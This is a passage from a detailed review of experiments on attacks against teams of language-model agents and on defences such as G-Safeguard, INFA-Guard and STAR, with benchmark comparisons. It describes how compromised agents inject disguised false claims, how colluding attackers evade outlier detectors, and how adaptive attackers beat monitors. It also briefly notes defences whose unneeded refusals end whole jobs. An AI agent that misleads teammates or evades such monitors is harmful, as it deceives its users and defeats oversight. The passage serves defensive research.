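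A more serious problem is that the designer's input may include the text of the attack. *G-Designer* attributes its robustness to the way it encodes agents, which it says can detect malicious inputs during training and cut the corresponding connections. The encoding uses the text of each agent's role, which a system prompt attack may change. If that text says the agent should mislead the others, the network can easily identify that agent, but a real attacker wouldn't reveal the agent's purpose this way.

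G-Designer's results fit this explanation. On GSM8K, the full system's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5% under attack, a loss of about 33 of the 1,319 questions. Without the part that encodes the agents' roles, it fell from 92.8% to 87.4%, a loss of about 71 questions. The encoding clearly matters, but researchers would have to give an agent an ordinary role description and corrupt only its behaviour to learn whether the encoding would help detect it.

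These GSM8K results are also more informative than the 0.3-point figure in the paper's abstract. They cover almost nine times as many questions, and the attack raised the share of wrong answers by half, from 5.0% to 7.5%.

Chen and colleagues credit GoAgent's robustness to a filter that discards information unrelated to the task. The filter runs while the program chooses groups and connections, using a description of the task and the groups. It doesn't read the messages agents later send one another, so it can't remove lies from them. GoAgent may still limit the damage by making few connections, but the paper doesn't test the filter with and without an attack.

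*Taming "Zombie" Agents* introduces AgentRevive, a framework that can suspend an agent and bring it back later. Zhang and colleagues estimate how unreliable each agent is from how far its messages differ from the average of the active agents. A suspended agent contributes a summary of its earlier answer, and it tends to return when the messages it receives become more consistent.

The paper reports that AgentRevive loses little accuracy under attack. However, its prompt attack differs from the MMLU test, so the result doesn't settle the dispute over G-Designer and ARG-Designer. AgentRevive's reliability estimate also assumes that the majority is right. If several compromised agents agree, the agent that differs most from the average may be the honest one.

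### Do chains stop errors or spread them?

Chains did badly in the experiments by Huang and colleagues and in the test with one liar, but Shen and colleagues found that chains were the best at containing errors.

In one study, researchers took 500 MMLU questions that a team of six GPT-3.5 agents had answered correctly, then forced one agent to give a wrong answer and recorded whether the team's final answer became wrong. They started with a complete graph and removed connections at random until only a chain remained. The measured damage was highest for the complete graph and up to 19% lower for the chain.

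The measure divides the effect of corrupting each agent by the square root of that agent's number of connections, then averages the results. In a complete graph of six agents, each agent has five connections, so each effect has a weight of 0.45. In a chain, the two end agents have one connection and the other four have two, so the average weight is 0.80. If all positions were equally harmful and the 19% is a relative reduction, the raw rate at which answers turned wrong would be about 2.2 times as high in the complete graph as in the chain. The weighting therefore understates how much better the chain did.

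The two findings can both be true, because a chain's result depends heavily on where the faulty agent sits. Every later agent has a chance to catch an error made near the start, but few agents remain to catch one made near the end. Shen and colleagues averaged over all positions. In Huang and colleagues' linear teams, the faulty agents were the ones that wrote the code, so the attack always hit the most important step.

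Removing connections between agents slows the spread of correct answers as well as errors. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 questions that the team had got wrong, and gave one agent the right answer. This time the complete graph did best, with a measured effect up to 10.5% higher than the chain's, because the correct answer reached more agents. Without forced answers, accuracy was highest for teams with a moderate number of connections.

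### Are larger teams safer?

Even without an attack, adding agents improves the accuracy of simple designs only slightly. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Shen and colleagues increased a complete graph from five agents to nine. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.7%, while the cost rose from $5.78 to $31.67. A chain's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.1%. In *G-Designer*, going from five agents to twenty raised the complete graph's accuracy by 0.6 points, or about one more correct answer. *RADAR* reports that extra agents eventually stop helping and can lower accuracy on MMLU.

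Under attack, the effect of team size depends on whether the number of compromised agents stays the same or grows with the team. This table extends the voting example from the first section, where each honest agent is independently right 80% of the time and all compromised agents vote for the same wrong answer.

| Compromised agents | Team of 5 | Team of 15 | Team of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
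| 20% of the team | 81.9% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| 40% of the team | 51.2% | 43.6% | 39.8% |

Larger teams do better when the fraction of honest agents, multiplied by an honest agent's accuracy, is above one half. If honest agents are 80% accurate and 20% of the team is compromised, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If 40% is compromised, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and each added agent makes a wrong outcome more likely.

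Real agents share mistakes, so they gain less accuracy than the table suggests. They gain even less when the attack is on the question, because the attack then reaches every agent. In the tests by Alavi and colleagues described earlier, even 25 agents could not restore the accuracy lost on hard maths problems.

A plain vote always gives the wrong answer when a compromised majority agrees on one. A team could still answer correctly if a judge decides on the evidence, as the orchestrator sometimes did when three of Liu and colleagues' five debaters were compromised, or if the "malicious" agents often answer correctly despite their instructions. A paper that reports tolerance to a compromised majority should therefore state how often those agents were actually wrong. It should also use enough questions to make the result believable, since ten correct answers out of ten would still be compatible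 with a true accuracy of 72%.

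## Can defences be ranked from published results?

Developers can't identify the best defence by comparing accuracy under attack across papers, because undefended teams can score anywhere from 9% to 90% in tests that share a name. Comparisons within one paper are safer, but even there the order of the defences often changes with the task, the backbone model and the attacker.

### One test, very different baselines

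Three papers report accuracy on GSM8K under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions or false claims in the text an agent reads. The table lists the accuracy of their undefended teams and the settings that might explain the differences.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | *When Agents Go Rogue* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no defence | 81.7% and 90.0% | 84.6% | 9.0% |
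| Backbone model | GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B | GPT-4o-mini | Probably gpt-oss-20b |
| Compromised agents | Unknown | 3 of 8 | Up to 40%, exact share unknown |
| Rounds | 3 | 1, then 3 more | Unknown |
| Topology | Random | Average of chain, tree, star and random | Unknown |
| Aggregation rule | Majority vote | Right if at least half of all agents are right | Unknown |
| Number of questions | Unknown, probably 60 | Unknown | Unknown |
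| Clean accuracy | Unknown | Unknown | 82.8% |

The first two papers report similar results. Shi and colleagues' undefended teams scored 85.5% with GPT-4o-mini and a random topology, 3.8 points above the 81.7% that Zhou and colleagues report. If the 81.7% comes from 60 questions, its 95% interval runs from about 70% to 89%, which includes 85.5%.

Zhou and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but their scores strongly suggest 60. Their main results table contains 80 accuracies, and 73 of them match multiples of 1/60 to one decimal place, when about five would do so by chance. Twenty questions repeated three times would give the same fractions and even less information. Some of the other seven accuracies may come from runs with missing answers. On GSM8K with Qwen3, for example, the Inspector's scores in the three rounds match 36, 36 and 32 right answers out of 39. If answers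 were missing there, the Inspector was scored on fewer questions than the other defences.

If two of five agents were compromised and the majority won, the attack in *When Agents Go Rogue* must have misled many of the honest agents as well as taking votes. A weak backbone model can't explain the 9.0% accuracy under attack, because the teams got 82.8% right without one. With two agents compromised, the team is right only when all three honest agents are right. If they err independently, a team accuracy of 9% means that each honest agent is right only 45% of the time (0.45³ ≈ 0.09). If they share mistakes, each is right even less often.

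By contrast, only 18.0% of agents in Zhou and colleagues' undefended GPT-4o-mini teams were wrong after three rounds. This rate probably excludes the compromised agents, because it was 6.7% after the first round, and a single compromised agent that is always wrong would make it at least 12.5% in a team of eight.

The attacks also differ. *When Agents Go Rogue* describes earlier injection tests as openly malicious and disguises its own false claims as ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues took their attack prompts from one of those earlier works, the paper that introduced G-Safeguard. The disguise may account for much of the gap, but so may the number of compromised agents or the number of rounds, and the published details aren't enough to separate their effects.

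### Following one defence from paper to paper

All three papers tested G-Safeguard, which isolates the agents it flags. These are its results on GSM8K.

| Test | No defence | G-Safeguard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 81.7% | 93.3% | 11.6 points |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 6.7 points |
| Shi and colleagues, random topology | 85.5% | 90.0% | 4.5 points |
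| Shi and colleagues, average of four topologies | 84.6% | 87.3% | 2.7 points |
| *When Agents Go Rogue* | 9.0% | 63.9% | 54.9 points |

Accuracy with G-Safeguard in place was lowest in the test where it helped most. Someone who looked only at accuracy with the defence would think it had done badly there.

The gain in accuracy from a defence is a better figure to compare than the final accuracy, but it is only sometimes similar across papers. Zhou and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both tested GPT-4o-mini teams with random topologies on PoisonRAG, a test in which the attacker plants false information in agents' memories. The defence G-Safeguard raised accuracy from 63.3% to 83.3% in the first paper and from 52.3% to 72.8% in the second. These gains of 20.0 and 20.5 points are almost identical, although the starting accuracies differ by 11 points.

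The same two papers report very different gains from G-Safeguard against tool attacks, but their scores measure different things. Both used InjecAgent, a dataset in which a tool's output contains hostile instructions. G-Safeguard raised the score from 33.3% to 88.7% in Zhou and colleagues' test, but only from 52.5% to 60.1% in Shi and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues count a team as successful if most of its agents resist the attack, even by doing nothing. Shi and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the agents did what the user asked, so doing nothing counts as a failure.

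Challenger, the instruction to question other agents' results, has an even more confusing record. In the paper that introduced it, it restored most of the lost accuracy on HumanEval. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, it lowered accuracy compared with no defence, from 81.7% to 71.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 90.0% to 84.7% with Qwen3. But it also reduced the share of wrong agents in the GPT-4o-mini teams from 18.0% to 14.2%, so whether Challenger ranks above no defence for those teams depends on the measure used.

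The 10-point loss is probably a net loss of six right answers. If six right answers turned wrong and no wrong answers turned right, the p-value is 3.1%. If eight turned wrong and two turned right, it is 10.9%. But Challenger's teams were also less accurate than undefended ones in every round with both backbone models, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole loss. One possible reason for it is that an agent that follows the instruction may challenge a right answer, and a team debating a maths problem has no compiler to check the answer with. The programming team in the original test could run its code, which settles many disputes.

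*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* tested the Challenger and the Inspector together, and they raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of benchmark, backbone model and attack. The gains were 19 to 42 percentage points with GPT-3.5, the model used in the original experiment, but only 1 to 9 points with Qwen-Plus and GPT-5-Nano. Differences in starting accuracy don't explain this gap. In one test on commonsense questions, undefended teams scored 17.5% with GPT-3.5 and 16.5% with GPT-5-Nano, and adding both defences raised those scores to 54.0% and 23.3%.

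### What the defence is allowed to change

Some defences do better partly because their designers give them more power over the team. SentinelNet, by contrast, only filters messages, and Feng and Pan assume that a defender can't alter the agents.

Zhou and colleagues' own defence, INFA-Guard, estimates separately whether each agent is compromised or infected, relying on the fact that an infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour. It replaces agents it considers compromised with copies of the least suspicious agent. For agents it considers infected, GPT-4o rewrites the reply, with instructions to give the correct answer. The agents themselves run on GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from GPT-4o being better at solving the problems. G-Safeguard, the closest rival in that paper, makes no calls to a language model.

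SAIGuard, a defence introduced by Shi and colleagues, simulates how a message would affect the team before delivering it. When the attack is on an agent's instructions, SAIGuard replaces the malicious prompt with a harmless one, so the agent becomes honest again. A company that runs all its own agents could do this, but it couldn't rewrite the instructions of another firm's agent. AcMAS needs to read the model's internal activations, which most companies selling access to a model don't provide.

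SAIGuard's average accuracy over four types of attack was 89.8%, compared with 80.1% for the next best defence. Most of that lead comes from tool attacks and poisoned memory. On GSM8K it beat G-Safeguard by only 0.65 points, and which defence did better depended on the topology. SAIGuard was ahead by 5.0 points in chains and 1.8 in trees, but behind by 1.8 in stars and 2.5 in random graphs.

Token use is no easier to compare. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the Inspector read more than twice as many tokens as all the agents it protected. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* reports that the Inspector and Challenger together raised total token use by only 40%.

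### Rankings that reverse within one table

Testing every defence in the same paper removes many of these problems, but it doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The table shows some of Zhou and colleagues' results with Qwen3. Its last column averages all five of the paper's tests, including two not shown.

| | Tool attacks | Commonsense questions | GSM8K | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
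| No defence | 86.7% | 16.7% | 90.0% | 57.0% |
| AgentSafe | 100.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 61.0% |
| Inspector | 96.7% | 21.7% | 82.1% | 62.9% |
| G-Safeguard | 93.3% | 78.3% | 96.7% | 87.0% |
| INFA-Guard | 98.3% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 91.0% |

AgentSafe has the best score on tool attacks and one of the worst on commonsense questions. If each test has 60 questions, it beats INFA-Guard by one question on tool attacks and loses by 39 on commonsense. AgentSafe restricts which information agents can see and checks their identities. That can stop a malicious tool from reaching its target, but it doesn't help an honest agent judge whether another agent's argument is right.

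In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides agent systems into seven layers, such as memory, tools and coordination between agents, and argues that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. But many attacks on teams aren't confined to one layer. INFA-Guard reads messages between agents and still resisted 98.3% of the tool attacks, probably because a misled agent's messages reveal the attack.

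The backbone model can also change the ranking. Averaged over the five tests, Challenger was better than no defence with GPT-4o-mini (63.4% versus 56.0%) but slightly worse with Qwen3 (55.3% versus 57.0%).

Some orderings in the table are more reliable. INFA-Guard beat G-Safeguard in eight of ten comparisons and tied in the other two, both on GSM8K. Most of its leads are five questions or fewer, so few would be convincing alone. But if the two defences were equally good and the comparisons were independent, all eight untied comparisons would favour the same defence only 0.8% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker if both backbone models were tested on the same questions. It is still fairly good evidence that INFA-Guard is better under these attacks, at least when its own designers run the test.

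### How an average chooses the winner

Papers usually settle such conflicts by averaging, but which defence ranks first can depend on what they average. In this invented example, an attack reduces accuracy a little on maths questions and a lot on commonsense questions.

| | Maths | Commonsense | Average accuracy | Average recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | |
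| Attack, no defence | 85% | 30% | 57.5% | |
| Defence A | 94% | 60% | 77.0% | 70% |
| Defence B | 87% | 72% | 79.5% | 45% |

Defence B has the higher average accuracy, but Defence A has the higher average recovery fraction. A recovers 9 of the 10 points lost on maths (90%) and 30 of the 60 lost on commonsense (50%), while B recovers 20% and 70%. One recovered point raises the fraction by 10 percentage points on maths but only 1.7 on commonsense, so averaging the fractions gives a maths point six times the weight of a commonsense point.

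A user who expects equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs would get more right answers from Defence B. Dividing the total gain by the total loss gives the same order, with 63% for B and 56% for A. This ratio always ranks defences in the same order as average accuracy when every defence faces the same tests, because the clean and attacked totals are then the same for all of them.

Average accuracy implicitly weights each kind of question by its share of the benchmark mix, which may differ from its share of the user's work. In the example, Defence A becomes the better choice if maths makes up more than 63% of the questions under attack.

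The mix of attacks also matters in Zhou and colleagues' results, where three of the five tests are prompt injection. With GPT-4o-mini, the Inspector's average is 6.6 points higher than AgentSafe's. If prompt injection, tool attacks and poisoned memory each counted for a third of the average, the lead would shrink to 0.8 points.

### When the attackers work together

So far the attack has stayed the same while the defences changed. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, from May 2026, also changes the attack. It tests teams of five agents, two of them compromised. The agents are arranged in a tree, debate for three rounds and then vote. The two compromised agents work independently in one version of the attack, and in the other they read each other's messages and adjust their arguments. The tests use three backbone models and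 400 questions from each of three benchmarks (MMLU, commonsense questions and logic puzzles).

Without a defence, coordination lowered average accuracy from 35.7% to 30.3%. This is a drop of 5.34 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms, although the abstract calls it a relative drop of 5.34%. GPT-5-Nano, whose average fell from 29.5% to 17.9%, accounts for almost three-quarters of the drop. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point, but its teams were already down to 18.1%.

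The paper's own defence, STAR, uses a language model to check each sentence an agent writes. It corrects sentences that seem false and excludes the most suspicious agents from the final vote. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the nine combinations of benchmark and backbone model.

| | Independent attackers | Coordinated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% |
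| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |

BlindGuard and G-Safeguard are almost equal against independent attackers and 11 points apart against coordinated ones. On commonsense questions with GPT-5-Nano, BlindGuard leads by 46.8% to 34.3% against independent attackers but trails by 28.8% to 45.3% against coordinated ones. With 400 questions, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

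G-Safeguard's average is higher against coordinated attackers, even though these attackers do more damage to undefended teams. Their messages may be more similar, which could make them easier for G-Safeguard to recognise. BlindGuard learns what normal agents look like and searches for outliers, so two compromised agents that support each other might stand out less. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

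STAR has the highest accuracy in 15 of the 18 combinations, and G-Safeguard has the highest in the other three, all on logic puzzles. These results also show that the paper's reported average improvement of 36.76% is in percentage points. The improvement is 34.3 points against independent attackers and 39.2 against coordinated ones.

STAR's checker detects lies and also writes the correct statement. On MMLU with GPT-3.5 and independent attackers, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3% when the researchers removed the corrections. Much of STAR's advantage may therefore come from the checker's ability to produce the right answer. Accuracy without an attack would help to show how much, but the main results don't include it.

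### Attackers who know the defence

The coordinated attackers adapt to each other but not to the defence, so in that sense the researchers still fixed the attack in advance. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

The simplest adaptive attacker picks the most damaging attack from a list. On the commonsense questions with GPT-5-Nano, accuracy averaged over the two attacks is 39.8% with G-Safeguard and 37.8% with BlindGuard, so the defences look about equally good. An attacker who knew which defence was running would work independently against G-Safeguard, reducing accuracy to 34.3%, and coordinate against BlindGuard, reducing it to 28.8%.

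Researchers can calculate a defence's worst case, meaning its lowest accuracy under attack, from any table that includes several attacks. This figure is still optimistic, because an adaptive attacker could invent an attack that isn't in the table. It is therefore better read as an upper limit on the defence's accuracy against a determined opponent, apart from sampling error.

Testing against a stronger adaptive attacker takes more work because the experimenter has to decide what the attacker knows about the defence and how many attempts it gets, and allow it the same number of attempts against the undefended team. Otherwise the attacked accuracy comes from a weaker attacker than the defended accuracy, and the defence looks less useful than it is.

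The main experiments in the papers on INFA-Guard, SAIGuard, AcMAS, STAR and SentinelNet don't include an attacker that adapts to the defence. *When Agents Go Rogue* leaves adaptive attacks to future work. It argues that an attacker would find it hard to gradually shift what AcMAS treats as normal behaviour without triggering the detector, which is plausible but untested. In research on single models, adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that looked strong against fixed attacks.

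### Detectors that have already seen the attack

A detector can also look better than it is if its training examples resemble the test examples. It may have learned to recognise the wording of one attack, which wouldn't help against an attacker who writes differently. SentinelNet, for example, reached 90% to 94% accuracy on the types of attack in its training data and 83% to 88% on new types, although Feng and Pan describe the new attacks as stronger.

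This kind of overlap could favour G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled examples of attacks, over BlindGuard, which learns only from normal runs. G-Safeguard did better on all three benchmarks in *When Agents Go Rogue* and on three of the four attacks in Shi and colleagues' tests. Bias against BlindGuard seems an unlikely reason, since four of the SAIGuard paper's seven authors also created BlindGuard. But Shi and colleagues based three of their attacks on earlier work, including the G-Safeguard paper, so G-Safeguard may have had an advantage that it would lose against an unfamiliar attack.

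Training a detector only on normal runs avoids this problem, but the detector may then treat unfamiliar work as suspicious, as AcMAS did when its tasks changed. AcMAS also doesn't rely on normal runs alone, because *When Agents Go Rogue* chose AcMAS's alarm threshold using labelled examples of honest and compromised agents from the same attack scenarios.

STAR needs no training, but its checker is a language model whose training data may include the MMLU questions and answers. If so, the checker would correct false statements more reliably on MMLU than on a company's own questions. Testing STAR on newly written questions would show how much this matters.

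A fairer comparison of trained detectors would test each one on a type of attack it wasn't trained on. With four types, researchers could train every detector on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each type has been left out of training once. They should also keep the test questions out of the training data, so that a detector can't succeed just by having been trained on the right answers.

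### Do defences face an unfair standard?

Defence researchers can reasonably complain that their work faces harder tests than attacks do. A paper can report a successful attack after testing it on one small team of agents with an old backbone model. A defence has to work on several benchmarks, preserve clean accuracy and withstand attackers who have studied it. Reviewers rarely ask whether an attack would still work once the developer had a chance to respond, even though a one-sentence warning recovered up to 28 points in an experiment described earlier.

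A common argument is that attack papers and defence papers make different claims. A single example can show that a team of agents can fail, but a defence paper can't prove through examples that the team never will. Attackers also have an advantage because they can often study a defence after the developer has installed it and try again after each failure.

This reply justifies a stricter test only for defences that claim to stop deliberate attackers. Many of the faults in these experiments, such as the random errors that AutoInject adds to messages, could just as well come from a careless agent. A careless agent doesn't adapt to the defence, so a fixed test is appropriate if the developer only wants to protect against carelessness. A defence that a skilled attacker can beat may still be worth having if it stops most other attackers with few drawbacks.

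Attack papers also often make broad claims, such as that one attack is stronger than another or that debate is a fragile design. These claims require the same care with sample sizes, backbone models and baselines as ranking two defences. The coordinated attack lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on average against undefended teams, but by only 0.4 points against teams with STAR. Its lead over the independent attack therefore depends on the defence, just as BlindGuard's ranking relative to G-Safeguard depends on the attack.

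## Do the results carry over to harder work and stronger models?

Most of the results so far come from short questions answered by small or older models. Companies also want teams of agents for longer jobs, such as building software, in which the agents use tools and depend on one another's earlier work. In tests of such work, a team's clean accuracy is still a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack, but rankings of topologies and defences carry over less well. No study appears to have tested this directly by running the same attack and defence on both short questions and longer jobs.

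### From one step to thirty

Suppose a job takes 30 steps and fails if any step goes wrong, and an attack lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. On a one-step question, accuracy falls by two percentage points, which a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss. On the 30-step job, it falls from 74% to 40%.

But longer work also gives agents more chances to notice mistakes, for instance when a program crashes or a search contradicts an earlier claim. If the team catches and fixes 90% of its wrong steps in time, accuracy on the job falls only from 97% to 91%. The same two-point drop on a quiz could therefore mean a loss of 34 points or of 6 on the longer job, depending on what share of its wrong steps the team fixes, which the quiz doesn't measure.

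Defences can also do more harm in long jobs. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) argues that a single unnecessary refusal can end a whole job, and that tests which score one turn at a time miss these cascades.

Quiz benchmarks usually reset the same agents before each question, so a false claim that the team accepts on one question can't affect the next. In a real job, that claim may stay in a shared file for weeks. Real agents also crash and get replaced. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that spread from agent to agent, reports that defences developed in simplified settings often fail to transfer to realistic ones and sometimes make attacks worse.

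### What simple questions do better

A script can grade a maths answer almost perfectly, but judging a long task is harder. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, used language models to judge whether agents had completed harmful tasks. Their review found 15 scoring errors and led to 20 corrections to the scorer. They then spot-checked 10% of the remaining logs and found that 7% of the scores were still wrong. They corrected those, but similar errors presumably remained in the logs they didn't check.

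Simple questions also take little time and compute to repeat. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) report that one team of software-building agents took 16 minutes and about 266,000 tokens, apparently for each task. At that pace, the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K would take 15 days if run one after another. Their web development benchmark has 20 tasks. Harder benchmarks also soon become easier as models improve. On an earlier set of web projects, a single agent's score rose from 54% to 80% when Lee, Kim and Woo replaced GPT-4o-mini with a model released nine months later.

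A third advantage of a quiz is that it has fewer settings to hold constant. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents with tools in five fields, including finance and healthcare. With Llama-3.1-8B as the backbone and the agents working in a fixed sequence, the team's safety score was 13.9 out of 100 in AutoGen, a software package for running agents, and 91.5 in CrewAI, a rival package. Few changes of topology or backbone model in the paper make as much difference. Quiz results also vary with the set-up, as the undefended GSM8K scores of 9% to 90% showed, but an experimenter can list most of the settings that matter.

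### When success means a harmful action

*TAMAS* has 300 adversarial cases covering six types of attack, and 100 harmless tasks. It mainly measures whether the agents carry out a malicious action, such as deleting records, so it has no accuracy under attack to compare with results on GSM8K. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of safety (S) and success on harmless tasks (U), 2SU/(S + U), which is low if either is low.

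Its results agree with the simpler tests in one respect. Averaged over the ten backbone models, instructions hidden in tool results succeeded 27% of the time when an orchestrator directed the AutoGen agents and 56% when the agents took fixed turns. Hierarchies also lost less accuracy than linear teams in the experiments with faulty agents. But the orchestrator gave no such protection when the malicious instruction was in the user's request. Those attacks succeeded 82% of the time with an orchestrator and 79% with fixed turns. The orchestrator reads the user's request itself, so it can be misled before any other agent starts work.

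The results for collusion seem to contradict the simpler tests. In the five-agent debates described at the start, three attackers did more damage when they agreed on an answer. In *TAMAS*, colluding agents succeeded only 3% to 13% of the time on average, compared with 44% to 47% for a single disruptive agent. The rule for success probably explains much of the difference, because a disruptive agent doesn't need a partner to succeed. Kavathekar and colleagues describe several cases in which one colluding agent completed its harmful action but the other failed, which lowered the rate.

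Hagag and colleagues compared topologies across three kinds of work. In their tests, a malicious user gave the instructions and no agents were compromised. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed. In a mesh, agents message one another without a central coordinator.

| | Harmful tasks | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 100 | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
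| Writing code | 160 | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop computer | 44 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star was the worst design for browser tasks and the best of the three team designs for code. A likely reason is that each specialist in the browser star saw only its own clicks or keystrokes, which looked harmless on their own. In the coding chain, a harmful request reached the later agents as an ordinary design document. The desktop results differ by only a few tasks, and the teams completed none of the 50 harmless desktop tasks, so that row provides little evidence about topology.

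These figures measure misuse, so they can't show which team gives the most accurate answers under attack. But they are a good reason not to assume that a topology that did well on MMLU will do well at everything else.

### A colleague who answers the wrong question

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Chen Huang, Yiyang Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UncoBench, a benchmark that keeps exact scoring but makes the agents depend on one another. A main agent must decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a set of conditions, and then calculate a number. It gets the facts by questioning other agents that each hold private records. An answer counts as correct only if both the decision and the number are right.

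Each of the 1,000 tasks comes in four versions. In one, all the colleagues are reliable. In each of the other three, one colleague at first gives evidence from the wrong context, leaves out a detail, or doesn't reply. For example, the main agent needs to know whether Marcus passed a clearance in March, and the colleague reports that he failed one in April. If the main agent notices and asks again about March, it gets the right record.

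| Main agent | All reliable | Wrong context | Missing detail | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Hy4-Flash | 99.2% | 55.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 7.7% | 47.5% | 76.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 5 when all colleagues are reliable, but 45 points less accurate when one answers from the wrong context. The main difference is that Opus followed up on the faulty evidence in 90.8% of cases and Sol in 46.6%. Most models handled missing replies well, probably because they are easy to notice. They did much worse when three colleagues failed in three different ways on the same task. Sol's accuracy fell to 19.6%, and the best of the six models shown, Gemini 3.8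 Flash, reached 45.2%.

As on the simpler benchmarks, clean accuracy hides large differences in robustness. The drops in accuracy differ in size from those under voting, because here the other agents cannot outvote the unreliable one. Only that agent has a fact needed for the answer, like the agent that looks up Tolkien's birthplace in the HotPotQA example.

The colleague in UncoBench makes an honest mistake and corrects it when asked properly, so Opus's 90.7% is no evidence that it would resist an agent that lied and kept insisting on April. The benchmark may also exaggerate everyday risk, since its makers checked that the wrong evidence always changes the answer. All 1,000 tasks follow the same basic plan, so they provide less information than 1,000 unrelated ones would. Still, a program generates the facts and the answer key, and each task serves as its own control, so a test of real teamwork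 can be as precise as GSM8K.

### Requirements that disappear on the way

A team of agents can drop something important and still produce a final answer that looks right. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three agents preparing a file that tells a company's servers what to run. One agent passes on the name of a verified software image, another names a different image, and the last writes a valid file without the verified one.

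Their 900 tasks score the process rather than the answer, measuring how often an agent breaks a rule under peer pressure, how far a marked piece of information travels, how widely a false fact spreads, and how much private information leaks into a later task. No model was best on all four. A false fact influenced 17.7% of later responses with GPT-4.1 mini and 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

With GPT-4.1 mini, marked information travelled almost all the way through fully connected teams, but on average only 50% of the way through teams where separate branches merge. An agent that combines several reports tends to discard what only one of them mentions. Across the four models tested, agents in merging teams lost the marker between 1.6 and 5 times as often per message as agents in chains.

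A senior agent that discards one agent's error may also discard a safety requirement that only one agent knows about, which complicates the case for hierarchies. This problem can't appear on HumanEval, because every agent can read the whole task.

*AgentCollabBench*'s results for fully connected teams agree with the MMLU experiment, in which such teams were best at spreading a correct answer. The benchmark gives less support to the finding that they also spread errors best, since topology significantly affected the spread of false facts for only one of the four models. The designers matched each task to a topology that suited it, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the results. Mazumder and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their measures predict success at the task.

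### One repair on easy and hard tasks

Lee and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested the Challenger and the Inspector on harder work. Together, these two repairs had restored 93% to 96% of the accuracy lost on HumanEval. The new tests cover desktop and web software projects, GAIA (questions that require web searches, documents and other tools) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table shows the results when random corruption scrambled, deleted or replaced words in some agents' outputs. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

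| | No faults | Faults, no repair | Challenger and Inspector | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 70.5% | 22.6% | 47.4% | 52% |
| Web software | 42.1% | 11.9% | 14.0% | 7% |
| GAIA | 32.3% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.5% | 41.4% | 51.7% | 41% |

The repairs recovered far less on GAIA than on HumanEval. They identified 99% of the affected agents but recovered only a tenth of the lost accuracy. An Inspector can rewrite a broken program, but it can't restore a web search result from a scrambled report.

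Harder tasks may not be the whole explanation, because the team, the backbone model and the faults also differ from the original experiment. AutoInject's errors look plausible, whereas text with 60% of its words missing is visibly damaged. The researchers who tested the repairs were also developing a competing defence. The software benchmarks are small, with 21 desktop and 20 web projects.

Lee and colleagues also shut agents down at random, a test that quiz benchmarks rarely include. With a 30% chance of losing each agent, accuracy on desktop software fell from 70.5% to 7.4%. With the Challenger and Inspector, it was 4.5%, since rewriting messages doesn't help when an agent has sent none. The paper's own defence, MA-Mesh, scored 71.1%. It has agents review one another's work and replaces those that fail or stop responding.

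Some of MA-Mesh's advantage comes from extra attempts at the work. On web software with no faults, its team scored 46.1% without the defence and 59.7% with it. With all three kinds of fault at once, the team scored 0% without the defence and 49.8% with it. The recovery fraction is 108%, but the 13.6-point gain in fault-free runs inflates this figure.

A cleaner experiment would run the same team, backbone model and version of AutoInject on both HumanEval and a larger set of software projects, with and without the Inspector. Comparing the two recovery fractions would show how much the difficulty of the work matters.

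### Is it the pipeline or the model?

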